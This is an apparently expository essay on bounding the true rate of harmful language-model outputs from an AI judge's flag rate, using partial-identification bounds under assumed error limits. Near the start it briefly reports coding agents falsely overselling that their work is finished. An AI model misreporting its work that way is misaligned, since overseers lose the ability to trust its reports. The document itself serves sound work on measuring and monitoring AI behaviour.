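# Worst-case bounds on harm rates from assumed limits on a judge's errors

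## What a flag rate says about the harm rate

Companies that run large language models want to know how often those models produce harmful outputs, such as instructions for making a weapon or a coding agent's false report that its work is finished. People can read only a small part of the traffic, so developers often have a second AI system, called a judge, label each output harmful or benign. The flag rate, q, is the share of outputs that the judge labels harmful. The harm rate, π, is the share that are actually harmful, which epidemiologists would call the prevalence. The two rates differ unless the judge's mistakes cancel out, and nobody knows exactly how many mistakes a judge makes on traffic that no expert has read.

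Suppose a judge flags 400 of 20,000 outputs, so that q is 2%. Rates of about this size occur in practice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* ran purpose-built judges over 8,600 transcripts of coding agents at work and found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions. When harm is this rare, the judge can easily make as many mistakes as there are real cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly warns that conversations involving psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so uncommon that small differences in measurement can noticeably change the reported figures.

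A flag rate q of 2% tells us nothing about the harm rate π unless we assume something about the judge. If we assume a limit on the judge's mistakes, we can work out an interval that contains π.

### The two-by-two table

Each output has a true label, harmful or not harmful, which is the one the written definition of harm would give if someone applied it without error. The judge also either flags the output or doesn't, so every output falls in one of four cells. An analyst who has only the judge's labels sees only the bottom row of the table below. The other rows are invented for illustration.

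| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Benign | 160 | 19,540 | 19,700 |
| Total | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |

In this table the harm rate is 300 out of 20,000, or 1.5%. But there could be anywhere from 0 to 400 wrong flags and from 0 to 19,600 misses, so about 7.9 million different tables have the same bottom row.

One piece of arithmetic connects the two rates in all of them. Write F for the share of all outputs that the judge wrongly flags, and M for the share of all outputs that it wrongly passes. The flagged outputs consist of the harmful ones that the judge caught, plus the wrong flags. The harmful outputs consist of those same catches, plus the misses. Subtract one from the other and the catches drop out:

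π = q − F + M

The harm rate equals the flag rate, minus the share of outputs that are harmless but flagged, plus the share that are harmful but not flagged. With the invented numbers, this is 2.0% − 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.5%. The identity holds exactly for any batch and any judge, and it requires no statistics or model of how the judge works.

The correction can be large. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) reports that 65% of 1,000 expert-checked responses were toxic, while GPT-4 flagged 56.2% and Claude-2 only 27.2% (both models are from 2023). Claude-2's error rates imply that, as shares of all the responses, about 4.8% were wrongly flagged and about 42.6% were toxic but missed. Subtracting the wrong flags from its flag rate and adding the misses gives the toxic share: 27.2 − 4.8 + 42.6 = 65.0.

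The flag rate and the harm rate differ only by the difference between F and M, so a judge can get the rate right while misjudging many individual outputs. If all 400 flags were mistakes and the judge also missed 400 harmful outputs, q and π would both be 2%, and not one flagged output would be harmful. Wrong flags cannot outnumber flags, so F is at most 2%, whereas M could in principle be as high as 98%. A low flag rate can therefore overstate the harm rate only slightly, but it can understate it by a large amount.

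### Five measures of error and their denominators

People describe a judge's mistakes with several rates. These are easy to confuse because they reuse the same few counts, but they differ in which group of outputs they divide by.

| Measure | Counted | Divided by | Value in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total error | 220 wrong labels | 20,000 outputs | 1.1% |
| False positive rate | 160 wrong flags | 19,700 benign outputs | 0.81% |
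| False negative rate | 60 misses | 300 harmful outputs | 20% |
| Precision | 240 correct flags | 400 flagged outputs | 60% |
| Miss share among unflagged outputs | 60 misses | 19,600 unflagged outputs | 0.31% |

Total error is F + M. Sensitivity (s), the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, is 1 minus the table's false negative rate, or 80% here. Specificity, the share of benign outputs that the judge passes, is 1 minus the table's false positive rate, or about 99.2% here. The miss share among unflagged outputs is also called the false omission rate.

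The 60 misses are 0.3% of all outputs, 0.31% of the unflagged ones and 20% of the harmful ones. The 160 wrong flags are 0.8% of all outputs, 0.81% of the benign ones and 40% of the flagged ones. A claim that a judge "is wrong 1% of the time" could allow for about 200 mistakes (1% of all outputs) or 3 (1% of the harmful ones), so it can't be used to bound the harm rate unless its denominator is stated.

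Total error also makes a judge look better than it is when harm is rare. A useless judge that never flagged anything would mislabel only the 300 harmful outputs, for a total error of 1.5%, only slightly worse than the 1.1% in the table.

The analyst can count three of the denominators (all outputs, flagged outputs and unflagged outputs) and can draw a random sample from any of these groups for an expert to read. Nobody can count the other two, harmful outputs and benign outputs, without already knowing π. Using false positive and false negative rates therefore brings in the unknown π, since F equals the false positive rate times (1 − π) and M equals the false negative rate times π.

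However, sensitivity and the false positive rate may carry over from one batch to another if the outputs are of a similar kind. Precision is much less likely to. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, reviewed a batch of 20,000 outputs of which only 30 were harmful, it would catch about 24 of the harmful outputs and wrongly flag about 162 benign ones. Its precision would fall from 60% to 13%.

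### Why the flag rate alone allows any harm rate

Replace F and M in the identity by their expressions in terms of error rates, and the flag rate becomes a mixture of correct and wrong flags:

q = sπ + (false positive rate) × (1 − π)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the same equation in different notation. One could solve the equation for π if one knew the sensitivity and the false positive rate exactly, but when only q is known, all three are unknown.

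This equation rules out no harm rate, although some equations with several unknowns do rule out some values. Suppose that a judge ignores its input and flags each output with a probability of 2%. If half of the 20,000 outputs are harmful, it flags on average 200 of the 10,000 harmful ones and 200 of the 10,000 benign ones, or 400 in all. If 1% are harmful, it flags on average 4 of the 200 harmful outputs and 396 of the 19,800 benign ones, which is again 400. The expected total is the same at every harm rate from 0 to 100%, so observing 400 flags is not evidence for one harm rate over another. Chen and colleagues prove this for any finite record of labels, including repeated labels from one judge or labels from several judges, so a whole panel could be uninformative.

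Even if we assume that a judge flags harmful outputs at least as often as benign ones, every harm rate from 0 to 100% remains possible. The random judge satisfies this assumption because it flags both kinds equally often.

Assuming only that the judge flags harmful outputs more often than benign ones does not help either. Suppose it flags 2.01% of harmful outputs and 1.99% of benign ones. It then does slightly better than chance, but if half of all outputs are harmful, its flag rate is still 2%. An assumption about the judge starts to exclude harm rates only when it specifies a minimum amount by which the judge beats chance. A general belief that the judge is good does not provide that number, even if the belief is justified.

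### Partial identification, and what more data cannot do

In econometrics, a quantity is partially identified when data and assumptions together narrow it to a set of values smaller than the full logical range but larger than a single point. This set is called the identified set. Here it contains every harm rate for which the two-by-two table can be filled in consistently with both the 400 flags and the assumptions about the judge. The set runs from 0 to 100% if there are no assumptions, and shrinks to one value if an informative judge's error rates are known exactly.

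This uncertainty differs in kind from sampling error. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces the formal distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated the two problems by asking what would still be unknown if one already knew the full probability distribution of the observations. In the example, suppose the judge had labelled every output the model ever produced and flagged exactly 2% of them. There would be no sampling error, but we would know no more about F and M than before.

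If the 20,000 outputs are instead a random sample from much larger traffic, the usual 95% margin around the flag rate is about 0.2 percentage points either way. A sample of 2 million would cut it to about 0.02 points. But if the judge kept making errors at the rates in the invented table, the larger sample would contain 16,000 wrong flags and 6,000 misses, and the flag rate would still be half a percentage point above the harm rate. Judging more outputs would measure the flag rate more precisely without bringing it closer to the harm rate. Manski makes the general point that problems of this sort call for better data rather than more of the same data.

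A confidence interval does not get around this. Chen and colleagues consider procedures that always report an interval, and whose interval contains the true harm rate at least 95% of the time however bad the judge is. They show that any such procedure must report the entire range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time, whatever the sample size. The narrow intervals usually reported around a flag rate are for the flag rate itself, and apply to the harm rate only under an assumption about the judge, stated or not.

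Narrowing the interval therefore requires assumptions, and stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. A tighter assumed limit on the judge's errors gives a narrower interval, but fewer people have reason to believe it.

### Sharp bounds

Bounds are sharp when every value between them is consistent with the data and assumptions. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) explains this for medical tests. Sharp bounds are the narrowest that the data and assumptions justify, so only more data or further assumptions can narrow them.

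If at least half of the 400 flagged outputs are harmful, and we assume nothing about the unflagged ones, then at least 200 of the 20,000 outputs are harmful, so the harm rate is at least 1%. It is exactly 1% if exactly 200 flags are correct and the judge missed no harmful outputs. It could also be 100%, since the assumption still holds if every output is harmful, and it could take any value in between, in steps of one output. The sharp bounds are therefore 1% and 100%. A lower bound of 0.5% would also be correct, but looser than necessary. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls a looser range like this an outer region. It contains all the possible values and perhaps some impossible ones, and people use it because it is often easier to derive than the sharp bounds.

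The upper bound of 100% in that case matters because checking the flagged outputs is the most obvious way to audit a judge. Such a check can set a lower bound on the harm rate, but it can't show that harm is rare, because it covers none of the 19,600 outputs where misses would be.

The interval is sharp only relative to the assumed limits, and if a limit is false, the interval may well exclude the true harm rate. Its ends are the lowest and highest harm rates that the limits allow (hence "worst-case"). The derivation assigns no probabilities to values within the interval, so it gives no reason to think the midpoint is a better guess than a value near either end.

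Bounds of this type are much older than AI judges. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, derived them for populations observed through data that contain errors. Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, treated records that put people or things in the wrong category, and expressed the assumptions as restrictions on the misclassification probabilities. In 2026, Chen and colleagues applied the approach to panels of labels from language models.

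## Bounds from a limit on total error

The simplest limit to state is one on total error. It assumes that the judge labels at most a share λ of all outputs wrongly, counting wrong flags and misses together. In the running example, λ = 1% allows up to 200 mistakes among the 20,000 outputs.

### The interval and its proof

By the identity π = q − F + M, the harm rate differs from the flag rate by M − F. Total error is F + M, and neither term can be negative, so M − F cannot exceed λ or fall below −λ. The harm rate therefore lies within λ of the flag rate. It also cannot be below 0 or above 1, so

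max(0, q − λ) ≤ π ≤ min(1, q + λ)

With q = 2% and λ = 1%, between 1% and 3% of the outputs are harmful, or between 200 and 600 of them.

To prove this interval is sharp, we need a two-by-two table for every harm rate in it, each with exactly 400 flags and at most 200 mistakes. Five of these tables appear below, one per row.

| Harmful, flagged | Harmful, not flagged | Benign, flagged | Benign, not flagged | Harm rate |
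|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 19,600 | 1% |
| 300 | 0 | 100 | 19,600 | 1.5% |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 19,600 | 2% |
| 400 | 100 | 0 | 19,500 | 2.5% |
| 400 | 200 | 0 | 19,400 | 3% |

In the top row all 200 mistakes are wrong flags, and in the bottom row all 200 are misses. We can get from the top row to the bottom by changing the true label of one output at a time. First we change flagged outputs from benign to harmful until all 400 flags are correct, then we do the same to unflagged outputs until there are 200 misses. Each change adds one harmful output, and the number of mistakes never exceeds 200, so every count from 200 to 600 is possible.

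The same construction works for any q and λ. If the harm rate π is below q, let F = q − π and M = 0. If π is above q, let F = 0 and M = π − q. In both cases the total error equals the distance between π and q, which is the smallest total error possible for those two values. So if 5% of these outputs are harmful, the judge is wrong about at least 3% of all the outputs.

Wrong flags and misses offset each other, so the interval can contain the true harm rate even when the limit is false. The invented table in the previous section has 220 mistakes, or 1.1%, which exceeds a limit of 1%. Its harm rate of 1.5% is still inside the interval from 1% to 3%, because the 60 misses cancel 60 of the 160 wrong flags. The interval excludes the true harm rate only if F and M differ by more than λ.

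With a real judge, the true rate can equal the upper bound. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that flagged 40 of 1,000 expert-labelled examples. All 40 flags were correct, but the judge missed another 160 positive cases. Its flag rate was 4% and its total error was 16%, so the true rate was 20%, the sum of the two.

### Corrupted and contaminated sampling

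The same interval follows from a general model of bad data. In *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, the working paper behind their 1995 article, Horowitz and Manski (1992) suppose that each recorded value is either the true one or a substitute from some other process. The analyst cannot tell which values are substitutes but assumes they make up at most a share λ of the data. The model has two versions, which differ in where the substitutes may fall.

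In corrupted sampling, the substitute verdicts may fall on any outputs. Those outputs could all be harmful or all be benign, so the harm rate lies between q − λ and q + λ.

In contaminated sampling, an output's chance of receiving a substitute label does not depend on whether it is harmful. If substitutes make up a share λ, the other outputs are a fair cross-section of the whole, with the same harm rate π, and they contribute (1 − λ)π to the flag rate. The substitutes contribute somewhere between 0, if none of them is a flag, and λ, if all of them are. Solving for π gives

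(q − λ)/(1 − λ) ≤ π ≤ q/(1 − λ)

again cut off at 0 and 1. A smaller share of substitutes gives an interval inside this one.

For the running example the contaminated interval is 1.01% to 2.02%. The lower end has hardly moved, but the upper end has dropped from 3%. If about 2% of outputs are harmful and 200 substitutes land without regard to harm, only about 4 of them land on harmful outputs, so they can hide about 4 cases. In corrupted sampling they could hide 200. The gap widens as λ grows, as these intervals for a flag rate of 2% show:

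| λ | Corrupted sampling | Contaminated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% to 2.5% | 1.51% to 2.01% |
| 1% | 1% to 3% | 1.01% to 2.02% |
| 2% | 0 to 4% | 0 to 2.04% |
| 5% | 0 to 7% | 0 to 2.11% |
| 10% | 0 to 12% | 0 to 2.22% |

The choice between corrupted and contaminated sampling matters less when the outcome is common. Horowitz and Manski computed both intervals for American household incomes in 1989. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000, but the Census Bureau had filled in missing answers for up to 12.1% of households. The share below $30,000 is between 39.4% and 63.6% under corrupted sampling, and between 44.8% and 58.6% under contaminated sampling.

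A substitute label can be correct by chance, so the λ of contaminated sampling is not a limit on total error. *Skip sequencing* (Manski and Molinari, 2008), a paper on questionnaire design, restates both models as limits on misclassification. Corrupted sampling is equivalent to assuming that total error is at most λ. Contaminated sampling is equivalent to assuming that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each at most λ, a special case of the separate limits in the next section. The second assumption is much stronger when harm is rare. With λ = 1%, it requires the judge to catch at least 99% of harmful outputs, whereas a 1% limit on total error allows the judge to miss a third of them, as in the bottom row of the first table.

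An even stricter assumption is that every label has the same chance e of being wrong, whether the output is harmful or benign. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (2020) calls this label-independent noise. The harm rate is then (q − e)/(1 − 2e), where q is the flag rate. If e is between 0 and 1%, a flag rate of 2% implies a harm rate between 1.02% and 2%. The harm rate cannot exceed the flag rate here because most outputs are benign, so random errors create more wrong flags than misses.

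A judge's errors resemble corrupted sampling, because they depend on what the judge reads. Most benign outputs, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, are easy to label, while a harmful output may be hard to recognise, for instance when an otherwise ordinary answer contains a dangerous instruction. The error rate among harmful outputs can therefore be many times the overall error rate. The judge that Collot and colleagues describe was wrong on 16% of all examples but on 80% of the positive ones. Putting its total error into the contaminated formula gives an interval from 0 to 4.8%, but the true rate was 20%.

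A similar failure occurs in the toxicity data of Chen and colleagues, at a much higher base rate. Claude-2 mislabelled 47.4% of all responses but missed 65.5% of the toxic ones. With λ = 47.4%, the contaminated formula gives an interval of 0 to 51.7%, which excludes the true toxicity rate of 65%, while the corrupted formula's interval of 0 to 74.6% includes it. For GPT-4 in the same data, both intervals contain the true rate, so the contaminated formula does not always fail, but an analyst who knows only the total error cannot tell when it will.

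Contaminated sampling would suit a fault in the software around the judge. If a server lost 1% of the judge's replies at random and the program recorded each lost reply as "benign", the lost labels would be unrelated to the content of the outputs. For the judge's own mistakes, the interval to use with a total-error limit is q ± λ.

### The breakdown point

As λ grows, the lower end of the interval reaches 0 at λ = q, and the upper end reaches 1 at λ = 1 − q. An end that has reached 0 or 1 no longer excludes anything. Horowitz and Manski call the smaller of these two values of λ, min(q, 1 − q), the identification breakdown point. Both ends are informative only when λ is below this point, which is the same for corrupted and contaminated sampling.

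The term comes from robust statistics, where an estimator's breakdown point is the largest share of bad data it can tolerate before the errors can push it to the edge of its possible range. Statisticians usually calculate it before seeing any data, to guard against the worst that could arrive. Horowitz and Manski calculate it from the observed data, which here means from q.

For a flag rate of 2%, the breakdown point is 2%. If the judge may be wrong about 2% of outputs, all 400 flags could be mistakes, and we can no longer say that the model produced any harmful outputs. An error rate below 2% is a demanding standard for ordinary data. Horowitz and Manski quote a 1986 textbook on robust statistics in which Frank Hampel and colleagues write that routine data usually contain 1% to 10% gross errors. Most of that range is above the breakdown point.

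Past the breakdown point, the other end of the interval may still be useful. At λ = 5%, the interval in the example is 0 to 7%, which rules out harm rates above 7%. The upper end does not reach 100% until λ reaches 98%. The interval includes every possible harm rate only when λ is at least as large as both q and 1 − q, which means allowing the judge to be wrong on at least half of all outputs.

Manski and Molinari obtained a one-sided interval of this kind from a survey of older men, 7.3% of whom reported needing help with bathing or showering. With a limit of 15% on total error, the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 22.3%. When they instead applied the limit separately to men who needed help and men who did not, the upper end fell to 8.59%. Under either assumption, it was possible that no one in the population needed help, because the limit was above the reported rate.

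### Why accuracy is a weak limit when harm is rare

People often describe a judge by its accuracy, which is 1 minus its total error. On traffic with 1% harm, the previous section's judge that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Putting q = 0 and λ = 1% into the formula correctly bounds the harm rate between 0 and 1%, but the judge's output adds no information. Its total error equals the harm rate, so we would already have to know that the harm rate is at most 1% to know that its total error is at most 1%.

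A judge that never flags anything can even be more accurate than useful judges. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 examples, 83 of which were violations. One caught 63 of the violations and was 85% accurate overall, and the other caught 47 and was 90% accurate. A judge that never flagged anything would have been 91.7% accurate.

Weather forecasters argued about the same problem in the 1880s. In 1884, the American meteorologist J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his "tornado" or "no tornado" forecasts had been correct. Critics responded within six months (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Most of the correct forecasts were for places and times where a tornado was never likely. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a later analysis from an Australian weather research centre, puts the improvement over random chance at 36%.

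Suppose a judge flags 0.5% of outputs, or 100 of 20,000, and we trust it to be at least 98% accurate, so that λ = 2%. The lower end of the range is −1.5%, which we replace with 0, and the upper end is 2.5%. The number of harmful outputs could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 500, up to five times as many as the judge flagged. If it were 500, the judge would have caught only 100 of them, a sensitivity of 20%, while still being 98% accurate.

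We would have to assume a total error below 0.5% to show that any harm exists in this batch, and at most 0.5% to show that the harm rate is no higher than 1%. Either way, the judge must classify at least 99.5% of outputs correctly. At a lower flag rate, showing that any harm exists would require a stricter limit, because λ has to be below q. The width of the interval depends on λ and not on how rare the harm is (except where an end is cut off at 0 or 1), so a limit that would be excellent for a common behaviour can be useless for a rare one. The limit must also apply to the traffic in question, so it can't be taken from accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign examples.

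The same problem affects comparisons between models. If the judge flags 2% of one model's outputs and 3% of another's, and λ is 1% for both, the intervals for their harm rates are 1% to 3% and 2% to 4%. These overlap, so the first model could be the more harmful one. The intervals separate only when the flag rates differ by more than 2λ. With λ = 1%, they always overlap if both flag rates are below 2%.

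### Why the flag rate cannot refute the limit

Whatever λ is, the flag rate q lies between q − λ and q + λ and also inside the contaminated interval. The harm rate could therefore always equal q, as it would if the judge had made no mistakes. Horowitz and Manski make the general point that when the only assumption is an upper limit on errors, the data can never reject the hypothesis that there are no errors.

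An upper limit λ on total error is compatible with every flag rate q, even when λ = 0, which means the judge is perfect. Suppose the judge flags 2% of traffic one month and 6% the next. With λ = 1%, the interval moves from 1%–3% to 5%–7%, whether the model has become more harmful or an update has made the judge flag harmless outputs. In the second case the limit no longer holds, but the calculation would not show this.

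The flag rate can contradict a claim that errors have some minimum rate, but not a limit such as λ, which only caps them. For example, a flag rate of 2% rules out the claim that the judge wrongly flags at least 3% of all outputs, because wrong flags cannot outnumber flags.

To test the limit, we need true labels for at least some outputs. If experts read all 400 flagged outputs and found 250 of them harmless, the wrong flags alone would be 1.25% of the 20,000 outputs, so a limit of 1% would be false. If they found all 400 harmful, the limit could still be false, because the judge might have missed more than 200 other harmful outputs.

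## Bounds from separate limits on false positives and false negatives

A limit on total error doesn't distinguish wrong flags from misses. Separate limits can describe a judge that wrongly flags very few benign outputs but misses many harmful ones. Suppose the judge flags at most a share α of benign outputs and misses at most a share β of harmful ones. In the running example, α is 1% and β is 20%.

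### The interval and the judges at its ends

The flag rate is q = sπ + fpr × (1 − π), where s is the sensitivity and fpr is the false positive rate. Sensitivity cannot exceed 1 and fpr cannot exceed α, so q is at most π + α(1 − π). Solving for π gives the lower end of the interval. Sensitivity is also at least 1 − β, and fpr cannot be negative, so q is at least (1 − β)π, which gives the upper end. With both ends cut off at 0 and 1,

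max(0, (q − α)/(1 − α)) ≤ π ≤ min(1, q/(1 − β))

For a flag rate of 2% the harm rate is between 1.01% and 2.5%, or between about 202 and 500 harmful outputs.

The number of harmful outputs is highest if the judge makes no wrong flags and misses as many harmful outputs as β allows. All 400 flags are then correct and make up 80% of the harmful outputs, so there are 500 harmful outputs and the judge missed 100 of them. The number is lowest if the judge misses nothing and makes as many wrong flags as α allows. That is 1% of about 19,800 benign outputs, or 198 wrong flags, which leaves 202 correct flags and therefore 202 harmful outputs.

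Chen and colleagues derive the same interval for language models from minimum values of sensitivity and specificity. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (Mondal and Wang, 2024) obtains the same formulas for survey answers when the analyst knows an upper limit on each misreporting probability. Setting both α and β to λ gives the contaminated-sampling interval of the previous section.

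### Each limit sets one end

Of the two limits, only α affects the lower end of the interval, and only β affects the upper end. In the example, limiting only the false positive rate would give an interval from 1.01% to 100%, and limiting only the false negative rate would give one from 0% to 2.5%. An analyst who can defend only one limit therefore still gets one useful end. The table gives the ends for a flag rate of 2%.

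| α | Lower end | β | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 1.51% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1.01% | 50% | 4% |
| 1.5% | 0.51% | 80% | 10% |
| 2% or more | 0 | 98% or more | 100% |

The same change in each limit can have very different effects because the false positive limit, α, is a share of benign outputs and the false negative limit is a share of harmful ones. Nearly all outputs are benign, so raising α by 0.1 percentage points allows about 20 more wrong flags and reduces the lower bound by about 0.1 points. Once α reaches q, all 400 flags could be mistakes and the lower bound is zero, so even a specificity of 98% is too low here to show that the model produced any harmful output.

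β applies only to the harmful outputs, so it multiplies the flag rate instead of adding to it. Even a judge that may miss half of all harmful outputs limits the harm rate to twice the flag rate. Mondal and Wang cite estimates that the probability of misreporting participation in a food stamp programme ranges from 23% in one American survey to 50% in another. If these figures were limits on the share of participants who deny taking part, true participation could be up to 1.3 times the reported rate in the first survey and up to twice the reported rate in the second.

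Separate limits therefore help most when flags are rare. In the previous section, a judge flagged 100 of 20,000 outputs, and a 2% limit on its total error allowed up to 500 harmful outputs. If we instead assume that the judge misses at most 20% of harmful outputs, at most 125 outputs are harmful. This is a strong assumption, though. A judge that never flags anything, like the one in the previous section, can satisfy a β below 100% only if none of the outputs are harmful.

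### Why the interval is sharp, and what a total-error limit adds

In the previous section, we proved sharpness with one two-by-two table for each harm rate π. The judge's mistakes in that table are all wrong flags if π is below q and all misses if π is above q. Because F − M always equals q − π, no other table with the same harm rate has fewer wrong flags or fewer misses. So if that table violates an upper limit on the judge's errors, every other table with the same harm rate does too.

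To find out whether a harm rate is possible, we only have to check this one table:

| Harm rate | Fewest wrong flags | Fewest misses | Error rate required | Within α = 1%, β = 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 300 | 0 | 1.51% of benign outputs | No |
| 1.5% | 100 | 0 | 0.51% of benign outputs | Yes |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | None | Yes |
| 2.25% | 0 | 50 | 11.1% of harmful outputs | Yes |
| 3% | 0 | 200 | 33.3% of harmful outputs | No |

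A harm rate π below the flag rate q requires a false positive rate of at least (q − π)/(1 − π), which is at most α exactly when π is at or above the lower end of the interval. A harm rate above q requires a false negative rate of at least 1 − q/π, which is at most β exactly when π is at or below the upper end. Every harm rate in the interval is therefore possible, so the interval is sharp. Chen and colleagues prove this with the same split at the flag rate. Because a harm rate of q is always possible, no flag rate is inconsistent with α or β, and the same is true of λ.

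We can add a limit on total error to these limits. The same table also has the smallest total error, so a harm rate remains possible exactly when it lies in both intervals, and their intersection is sharp. In the example, a total-error limit of 1% changes nothing because its interval, 1% to 3%, contains the one we already have. A limit of 0.8% gives 1.2% to 2.8%, and the intersection is 1.2% to 2.5%.

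In the toxicity data of Chen and colleagues, the true rate was 65%, and GPT-4 had a false positive rate of 12.9% and a false negative rate of 20.5%. Using these two rates as limits gives an interval of 49.7% to 70.7% for the true rate, while using only GPT-4's total error of 17.8% gives a wider interval of 38.4% to 74.0%.

For Claude-2, the separate limits bound the harm rate between 15.6% and 78.9%, compared with 0 and 74.6% from its total error. Each interval is tighter at one end, and combining them gives 15.6% to 74.6%. The error limits come from the same responses as the flag rates, so the calculation illustrates the formulas but does not test whether such limits would hold on new data.

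### Limits on precision and on the miss share

The analyst can also limit the judge's errors among the flagged and the unflagged outputs. The harmful outputs are the correct flags plus the misses, so

π = precision × q + miss share × (1 − q)

Assume that at least 70% of the 400 flagged outputs are harmful and that at most 0.3% of the 19,600 unflagged outputs are. The harm rate is lowest if precision is exactly 70% and the judge missed nothing, which gives 280 harmful outputs out of 20,000, or 1.4%. It is highest if every flag is correct and 0.3% of the unflagged outputs are harmful, which adds about 59 misses to the 400 correct flags and gives about 2.29%. We know the sizes of both groups, so neither bound requires solving for an unknown denominator.

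Chen and colleagues prove that each of these ends is sharp when only its own limit applies. The ends are also sharp when both limits apply, by the argument from the previous subsection, because a limit on precision caps wrong flags and a limit on the miss share caps misses. All the limits so far therefore combine by intersection.

| Assumed limit | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Total error at most 1% | 1% | 3% |
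| False positive rate at most 1% | 1.01% | 100% |
| False negative rate at most 20% | 0 | 2.5% |
| Precision at least 70% | 1.4% | 100% |
| Miss share among unflagged outputs at most 0.3% | 0 | 2.29% |

Anyone who accepts all five limits takes the highest lower end and the lowest upper end, which are 1.4% and 2.29%.

Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objects to starting from limits of this kind. He was responding to Manski and Molinari, who had assumed in a study of early COVID-19 testing that between 60% and 90% of negative results were correct. This assumption implies that 10% to 40% of the people who tested negative were infected, so no test results could have brought the upper bound on the infection rate below 40% or the lower bound to zero.

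Users of the assumption could easily overlook that it also implied a low detection rate. If 10% of tests were positive, it put the infection rate among tested people between 19% and 46%, which meant that the test detected only 22% to 53% of infections. Stoye considers those values far too low to be plausible and instead uses a range of 70% to 95%, which the medical literature supported at the time.

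Limiting the miss share to at most 0.3% sets no minimum, so it does not rule out a harm rate of zero. But it means assuming that 98% of the traffic contains almost no harm, which is a large part of what the analyst wanted to find out. Stoye checks such limits by working out what they imply about sensitivity. In the worst case here, the judge catches 280 harmful outputs and misses about 59, so its sensitivity is at least about 83%. Assuming both limits is therefore reasonable only for someone who would also claim a sensitivity that high.

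Conversely, the limits α = 1% and β = 20% imply that precision is at least about 50% and that at most 0.51% of the unflagged outputs are harmful.

Stoye prefers sensitivity partly because medical studies measure it. That reason is weaker for an AI judge, because the groups experts can sample directly are the flagged and unflagged outputs. Limits on precision and on the miss share may therefore have better evidence, at least for the traffic the experts sampled.

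### Limits from both sides

The limits so far allow the judge to be perfect, but an analyst may know that it isn't. Suppose past checks suggest that the judge wrongly flags between 0.2% and 1% of benign outputs and that its sensitivity is between 80% and 95%.

If we knew both rates exactly, we could solve the flag-rate equation for the harm rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* does:

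π = (q − fpr)/(s − fpr)

For GPT-4 in the toxicity data, this gives (56.2 − 12.9)/(79.5 − 12.9), or 65.0%, which matches the experts' figure. If we have ranges instead of exact values, we need the highest and lowest results the formula can give.

If sensitivity rises while fpr stays the same, the denominator grows and π falls, because fewer harmful outputs are enough to explain the same flags. If fpr rises while sensitivity stays the same, the numerator and the denominator shrink by the same amount. The numerator is the smaller of the two as long as q is below s, so it shrinks by a larger proportion, and π falls again. (In calculus, the derivative with respect to fpr is −(s − q)/(s − fpr)², which is negative.) The highest harm rate therefore comes from the lowest values of both rates, and the lowest harm rate from the highest values of both. The four corners are:

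| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 80% | 2.26% |
| 0.2% | 95% | 1.90% |
| 1% | 80% | 1.27% |
| 1% | 95% | 1.06% |

The interval is 1.06% to 2.26%, and it is sharp because the formula varies continuously from one corner to another and so passes through every harm rate in between. This requires sensitivity to exceed fpr throughout the ranges. Mondal and Wang impose nearly the same condition by assuming that the two error rates sum to at most 1. If an endpoint falls below 0 or above 1, we replace it with 0 or 1.

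Most of the narrowing comes from the minimum false positive rate. It means that at least 39 of the 400 flags are wrong, so at most 361 are correct. Even if the judge catches only 80% of harmful outputs, there are at most about 451 of them. Without that minimum, the upper bound would be 500. The 95% ceiling on sensitivity raises the lower bound only from about 202 to about 213.

A minimum false positive rate can put the whole interval below the flag rate. If we raise the minimum from 0.2% to 0.5%, the upper end falls to 1.89%. The judge must then make more wrong flags than misses, so the flag rate overstates the harm rate.

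Stoye uses a range of this kind for COVID-19 tests, with a sensitivity of 70% to 95% and no false positives. If 10% of tests are positive, between 10.5% and 14.3% of the tested people are infected. He notes that his derivation still holds if sensitivity varies within that range.

For a judge, this means the limits apply to its average error rates over the traffic. Suppose it misses 5% of blatant cases and 60% of subtle ones. With 240 blatant cases and 60 subtle ones, its sensitivity is 84%, which is inside the range. With 150 of each, its sensitivity is 67.5%, which is outside the range, although the judge is no worse at either kind.

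Once we assume minimum error rates, intersecting with the interval from a total-error limit no longer gives the sharp set. For example, a 0.3% limit on total error gives an interval of 1.7% to 2.3% by itself, and intersecting that with the interval from the two-sided limits above gives 1.7% to 2.26%. But at a harm rate of 2%, the judge must wrongly flag at least 0.2% of the benign outputs, and since q equals π, it must also miss an equal number of harmful ones. Its total error would be at least 0.39%, which is above the 0.3% limit. Checking every harm rate this way leaves only 1.89% to 1.91%, so the intersection is valid but far wider than necessary.

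### When no harm rate fits, and when every harm rate does

The limits can also contradict the flag rate. Suppose the judge flags only 20 of the 20,000 outputs, or 0.1%. We assumed it wrongly flags at least 0.2% of benign outputs, so a batch with no harmful outputs should contain at least 40 flags. Any harmful outputs would raise that minimum, since the judge flags at least 80% of them. No harm rate is consistent with 20 flags, so the identified set is empty and at least one assumption must be false.

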